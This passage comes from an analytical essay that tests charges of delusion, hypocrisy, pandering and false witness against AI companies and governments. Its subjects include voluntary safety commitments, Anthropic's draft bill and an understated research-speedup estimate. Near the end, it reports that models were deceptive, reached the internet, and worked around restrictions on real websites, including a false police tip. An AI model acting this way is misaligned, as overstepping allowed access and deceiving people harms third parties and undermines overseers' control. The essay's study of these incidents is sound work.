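During 2026 the AI Futures Project publicly reported its mistakes and revised its forecast dates when new evidence arrived. This suggests that its forecasters are willing to change their minds, so they do not seem deluded, even if their latest forecast turns out to be wrong.

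Forecasters can change their predicted date for superintelligence more easily than they can give up the belief that it would be dangerous, and they could revise the date for years without reconsidering that belief. They should also say what would convince them that the danger is small, just as Narayanan and Kapoor should say what would convince them that it is large.

Complacency about AI is plausible, especially among officials who rely on commitments they have not checked. A general charge of delusion against either side is unsupported, because it would require evidence that particular people understood the case against their view and still believed what was comforting.

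### Should people hand decisions to AI?

The debate about deferring to AI became unusually public in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, that some Anthropic employees expected people to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and thought people should do so in many cases. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned against losing "agency and control".

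Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it carry out tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, according to *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of Axios's follow-up article. He thought giving AI more freedom in such tasks was often clearly desirable and would save many lives.

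Each side had reasons to present itself well, since Anthropic had just gone public and Wang and Altman work for its competitors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject, some of which Axios had cited. These interests are a reason to examine each side's claims, but they don't show who was right.

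Deference to AI is not always unwarranted. If a system has driven millions of miles with fewer injuries than human drivers, a passenger has good grounds to trust it. The tests for a human adviser apply here too:

- **Competence.** Engineers can check whether software runs and doctors can test whether a drug works. There is no comparable test of whether a system is good at deciding how much the living owe to later generations.
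- **Independence.** A company that trains an AI system may have an interest in its advice. Asking several copies of the same system adds little, because they are likely to share the same faults.
- **Record.** People can compare a system's past medical predictions with what happened to the patients. No AI system has governed a country, and a good record in medicine would be weak evidence that it could.

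Amodei's distinction between tasks and government fits these tests fairly well, but many small tasks can add up to something larger. When AI writes more than 90 per cent of a company's code, the company's engineers may struggle to check it all, and their later decisions will depend on work that nobody has read. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem, saying it may make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

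A permanent handover of power to AI systems would also bind later generations, who would have had no say in it. Voters can dismiss a bad government, but these generations could not reverse the handover, even if the reasons for it had been poor. People alive now could therefore avoid difficult choices and leave the consequences to their successors. This is a reason to keep any transfer of power reversible, even one that looks well justified at the time.

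"Keep humans in charge" can be an equally poor substitute for argument. People make fatal mistakes on the roads and in hospitals, so insisting that a human decide also carries risks. Someone who rejects a safer system merely because it is a machine has not examined those risks.

**Deferring to famous scientists.** Both sides in the extinction debate also rely on human authorities. Chatonsky cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, who puts the chance that AI causes extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. Price recommends listening to experts, but acknowledges that major figures disagree. Hinton's expertise in how AI learns is good evidence that the concern deserves attention, but weaker evidence for a particular percentage, since nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. Many signatures on one statement are also less informative than the same number of independent judgements.

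Amodei's reply does not support the charge that Anthropic's leaders want people to defer to AI in government, and some employees' expectations are not company policy. A slide into unwarranted deference is plausible because it could happen without anyone favouring a handover. Officials and engineers would only have to keep accepting answers they no longer have the time or skill to check.

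## Which mechanisms are visible in what AI companies and governments promise and do?

AI companies and governments have made many public promises about safety since 2023, some with deadlines. Critics can compare these promises with what happened next, which makes hypocrisy, pandering and false witness easier to investigate than a private delusion. But critics can easily accuse a company of breaking a promise it never made, so they need to check what it promised.

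### Signing a warning and building anyway

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Their companies have since built far more powerful systems, and critics often call this hypocrisy.

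According to Beck, hypocrites falsely present themselves as meeting a standard. The statement said that the world should give the risk priority, but not that anyone should stop building AI. A car maker can sincerely call road deaths a national priority and go on selling cars, though we would expect it to make its own cars safe.

Amodei has since described his company in terms that its conduct could contradict. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". He also gave the usual defence of careful developers, that if they stay out, humanity loses the benefits of AI or authoritarian governments get it first. Since he also considers building it too fast reckless, he says Anthropic tries to build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that other companies have to compete with it on safety. He calls this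 a "race to the top".

A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), argues that how dangerous an AI system is depends on how its developers train it, test it and hold it back, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

This defence is better than simply saying that a rival will build AI anyway, because it can hold even if the rival keeps building, provided the rival becomes safer. In the earlier calculation, a careful company that added a system with a 5 per cent risk raised the total risk from 10 to 14.5 per cent. To bring the total back to 10 per cent, the careful company's example would have to cut the rival's risk from 10 to about 5.3 per cent.

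The calculation is more favourable to a careful new company when the industry is crowded. Four rivals with a 10 per cent risk each create a total risk of 34 per cent. A fifth, careful company leaves that total unchanged if its example lowers each rival's risk to about 8.8 per cent. But if its success makes the others hurry instead, it increases their risk as well as adding its own.

Evidence for the defence would therefore have to come partly from other companies. Anthropic published a safety policy with danger thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within a year. This fits the idea of a race to the top, but the British government was also asking companies for such policies that autumn, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written theirs without Anthropic's example.

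Other evidence would have to come from the company's own behaviour. It should give up money or its lead when its test results warrant it, let outsiders check whether its systems are safer, support laws that bind it as well as its rivals, and tell investors the same things it tells the public.

Anthropic's record with investors is mixed. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the document an American company must publish before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow down alone, and that it would lose to its rivals unless AI took over more of its research. A month earlier, Amodei had written that the industry must improve its models more slowly.

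Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on the first page of the prospectus that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and "the long-term benefit of humanity".

It is also consistent to call for everyone to slow down while refusing to do so alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country can sincerely want a treaty and still keep its factory open until the others sign. But anyone who gives this reason should work hard for the treaty.

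That these leaders signed the statement and kept building AI does not by itself show hypocrisy. Anthropic plausibly claims credit for more caution than it practises, and the laws it asks for are one of the better tests of whether it does.

### The promises of 2023

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangers, let outsiders report flaws, and protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained system. The White House called the commitments "a critical step toward developing responsible AI".

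In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 smaller ones and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had kept each one. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every item and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

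The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 77 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent, but that cannot be right, since no company scored above two-thirds and five such scores spread over 16 companies would average only 21 per cent.)

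| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 of 16 |
| Share information about risks through such a forum | 7 of 16 |
| Share safety information with governments | 2 of 16 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk on the White House's list | 2 of 16 |
| Give their trust and safety teams real power | 2 of 16 |
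| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

The promises that all 16 companies kept were easy ones. Companies that sell AI already have a reason to tell people what it can do. All of them met the promise to join a forum by belonging to the same government consortium, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether anyone there shared information about risks.

A company can score low without having broken its word because, with one exception, the companies never promised to publish evidence. They also have good reasons to keep secret how they guard their model weights. High scores can also be misleading. The average score for labelling AI-made images and sound was 92 per cent, largely because half the companies didn't make any and so received the points automatically.

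The companies' own replies were more favourable. *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories in 2024 how they had kept their promises, and six answered. Wang and colleagues recount that the magazine found progress on testing, watermarks and safety research but less on sharing information and on letting outsiders report flaws. Some of the scores are out of date. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let federal officials examine new models before release.

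The commitments had the form of pandering. Voters wanted to hear that someone was dealing with AI, and the White House could announce that leading companies had promised to behave responsibly. Much of the wording was so vague that no company could break it, such as the commitment to "advance" privacy. The White House also set up no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises, so it could not reliably find out whether the promises worked.

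However, three months after the first announcement, the Biden administration issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. It would have had less reason to add legal duties if it only wanted applause. President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025, but the companies' promises remained. Pandering is plausible here, though more so for companies that showed no sign of keeping their promises than for the officials who asked for them.

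### The White House Accord

President Trump signed new voluntary commitments with AI companies, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. But the administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

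Neither deadline had passed by early December, so nobody can yet say whether the companies have kept these promises, but people can already judge how well they are written. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and let the public check the results. The Accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments because whether a company has an auditor on 31 December is a yes-or-no question.

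The promise to have a safety team is much weaker, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had safety teams long before the Accord and could keep this promise without changing anything. Gardiner makes the same complaint about countries whose pledges in the Paris process were things they already planned to do.

Most of the value will depend on the auditors. An auditor whom the company chooses, pays and can dismiss may hesitate to report bad news, although financial auditors work under similar arrangements and are legally accountable. The deadline for hiring auditors is also a month before the deadline for the standards, so the first auditors may have to start without an agreed list of things to check. By February the public should be able to see who the auditors are and whether the standards are specific. It will take longer to learn whether an auditor has reported a problem that would be expensive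 to fix and whether the company acted on it.

The government's record on openness gives some reason for concern. An executive order in June 2026 led to a separate voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of policy advocates asked the president to make that framework public.

The same government also wants AI companies to move fast. In its 2025 action plan, it declared that America was in a race for "global dominance" in AI, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). It is a large customer too. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House celebrates agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on the military's classified networks. A government can sincerely want AI to be both powerful and safe, but officials who depend on these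 companies may find it harder to punish them, and would have a motive to accept an Accord that looks stronger than it is. If they present the Accord as protecting later generations from AI and never check the audits, it will be a shadow solution. There is not yet any evidence to support or refute the charge of pandering.

### Political spending

Companies and their leaders also spend money on elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political funds that started with more than $100 million. It backs candidates who prefer a light national framework for AI to stricter state laws. The next month Meta announced its own fund to support state politicians friendly to the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which favours stronger safeguards.

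The backers of Leading the Future argue that fifty different sets of state rules would slow American companies and help China. Someone could believe this and also take the risk of extinction seriously. Brockman also donated his own money, so critics can't treat his donations as OpenAI's conduct.

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. Two years later he told another committee that it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies could release them. He took both positions in public, and openly giving up a standard is not hypocrisy. But his new view suited his company, and he would be more convincing if he explained what he had learned in between that made licensing look worse, especially as the systems had become more powerful.

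Anthropic's donation is consistent with its public support for regulation, but it doesn't prove good motives either. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse the company of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wants rules that would burden its competitors more than itself. Political spending is fairly good evidence of what a donor wants but very weak evidence of why, so none of these donations alone establishes pandering or hypocrisy.

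### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

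Independent evaluators would examine the companies and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) adds that a federal judge, instead of an agency, would have the power to halt a model, and that the bill would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

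Advocates of AI safety were furious. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. For years, he wrote, Anthropic had justified being at the front of the industry partly by the influence this would give it in Washington, but when it used that influence, it asked for less than others were already proposing. He also feared that a weak law would remove the pressure for a better one.

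A law that lets the government act only against "imminent" dangers would mainly protect people alive now. Suppose officials had good evidence that a system would slowly make a country's power grid impossible to run without it, and that the damage would come in twenty years. The government could not use the law against the system, even if the danger were enormous, because it would not be imminent.

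A spokesperson for Anthropic defended the proposals as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and said the company had been recommending them to legislators since June as part of its Advanced AI Framework. If the draft matches that framework, Anthropic asked for the same thing in public and in private. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company also promised to revise the bill after the criticism.

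Anthropic could also argue, as defenders of the Paris Agreement do, that a modest law that passes is better than a strict one that fails. Whether this is a good argument depends on what Congress would accept. Hashim thinks legislators are now unusually willing to act, and if he is right, the company made a concession before anyone had demanded one.

It is plausible that the bill was pandering, in that it offered legislators a way to act on AI safety without asking much of the companies. It is also plausible that Anthropic weakened its demands to suit its business. Neither has been shown, because the draft shows what Anthropic proposed but not how it decided. Records of that decision would help, for instance if they showed that staff had recommended a stronger version and managers had removed parts of it because of cost. Anthropic's response to the FRONTIER Act would also help, because a company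 that sincerely saw its own bill as a minimum would support the stronger one if it had a chance of passing.

### What Anthropic said about the speed of its research

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a closer test of false witness, because outsiders could compare its public and private versions. One danger it covered was that AI would speed up AI research until people could no longer control it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), one way to reach the threshold is for the company to make as much progress in one year as it would once have made in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to produce even faster progress. If Anthropic reaches the threshold, it takes on new duties, such as monitoring its own staff and AI systems more closely.

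In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but said the speedup was less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup by a factor of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

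METR calculated from one of the private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then.

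The public sentence was true on Anthropic's best estimate, but it was misleading because it left out the company's doubt about whether it was below its threshold. A reader of the public report could easily have concluded that the company was safely below it. These measurements are too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's main analysis of later benchmark results put the increase at 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

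Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote in response that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study published on the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish did not dispute that the company had withheld a lot, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

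The company's official position changed quickly that autumn. Zinner traces it through successive versions of the share filing:

- **26 October.** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November.** It added that this had already happened to it in the past, and that it might "imminently" meet its threshold.
- **10 November.** It announced that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current ones.

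A day before the last of these, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. He found no public announcement of the decision outside the filing, which investors would see but most other people would miss.

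The charge of false witness is plausible because Anthropic's public report understated the uncertainty its authors had expressed in private, and readers had no other way to find out. The charge that Anthropic set out to deceive them is unsupported. Most of the researchers involved, at METR as well as Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. Someone may have removed the figures to protect trade secrets without noticing that the remaining sentence sounded too confident.

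It is also hard to say which motive would explain the understatement. A company had a reason to report slow progress if it wanted to avoid new safety duties, but a reason to report fast progress if it was about to sell shares, since investors may pay more for a business whose products help to improve themselves. Because greed could explain an error in either direction, a critic can't learn much from the error.

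A pattern of errors would be more informative. METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous report, objecting in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the report's argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Both mistakes made the situation look more reassuring than it was. But if honest mistakes are as likely to alarm people as to reassure them, two in a row will both be reassuring a quarter of the time, while five or six reassuring mistakes in a row would be hard to put down to chance.

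The gap between what ExxonMobil's scientists knew and what its chief executive told the public was far wider than the gap in Anthropic's case. Unlike ExxonMobil, Anthropic also gave an outside evaluator the figures that exposed the problem, and it changed its public position within three months.

### Do pauses and confessions count against corruption?

Some AI companies have recently done things that cost them money or embarrassed them, which would be surprising if moral corruption explained all their behaviour.

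OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it described the pause and wrote that frontier training now takes place without a live internet connection. Around the time of the pause, it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people gave it.

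Shelving a finished model is costly, since the company has already paid to train it and its rivals keep selling theirs. OpenAI's decision to do so therefore counts against the claim that its safety tests are only for show. It counts for less if a less scrupulous company would have done the same, and one that cared only about profit might have, because customers don't want a system that deceives them. If a sincere company would be twice as likely as an insincere one to hold the model back, someone who started at even odds should end up about 67 per cent confident that OpenAI is sincere. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

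**Reporting one's own failures.** In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. The models had usually worked around a restriction when they should have stopped. The company called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. *Fortune* reported that month that, in one case, a model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to find and report this, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

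A company's admission is better evidence of its honesty when outsiders were unlikely to discover the failure. The police or another agency might eventually have traced these actions to Anthropic, so the company had a selfish reason to disclose them first. It had less reason to disclose a failure that only it could see. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) notes that the company admitted to an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed at the time, in one of the filters meant to block dangerous questions about chemistry and biology. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) was impressed that the company chose to reveal so much, some of it alarming, provided it was not leaving out the worst.

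The warnings in the share filing are weaker evidence of candour, because American companies disclose risks in such documents partly to avoid being sued by investors. When Anthropic admitted there that it had noticed an acceleration too late, it protected itself as well as informing the public.

Self-disclosure also affects which companies get caught. Anthropic appears often in these disputes partly because it publishes long reports about its own risks and let METR read a private one. If a company published nothing, critics would have no public claims to compare with its private figures. If journalists and campaigners punish only the mistakes that companies report, companies will learn to report less. It is better to compare what different companies would have to reveal under the same rules, which is one reason the Accord's auditors matter.

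These acts count against the general charge that AI companies don't care about safety, but they don't refute specific charges, because a firm with thousands of employees can hold back a dangerous model in September and lobby for a weak law in October. They are also only weak evidence against the tyranny of the contemporary. OpenAI paused because a model had reached the internet, and Anthropic changed its tests because its models were interfering with other people's websites. Both were protecting people alive now, including themselves, as Gardiner's theory predicts the present generation will do. It would be stronger evidence against the theory if a company accepted years of delay, and lost its lead, to reduce a danger that its leaders, staff and customers would never live to see.
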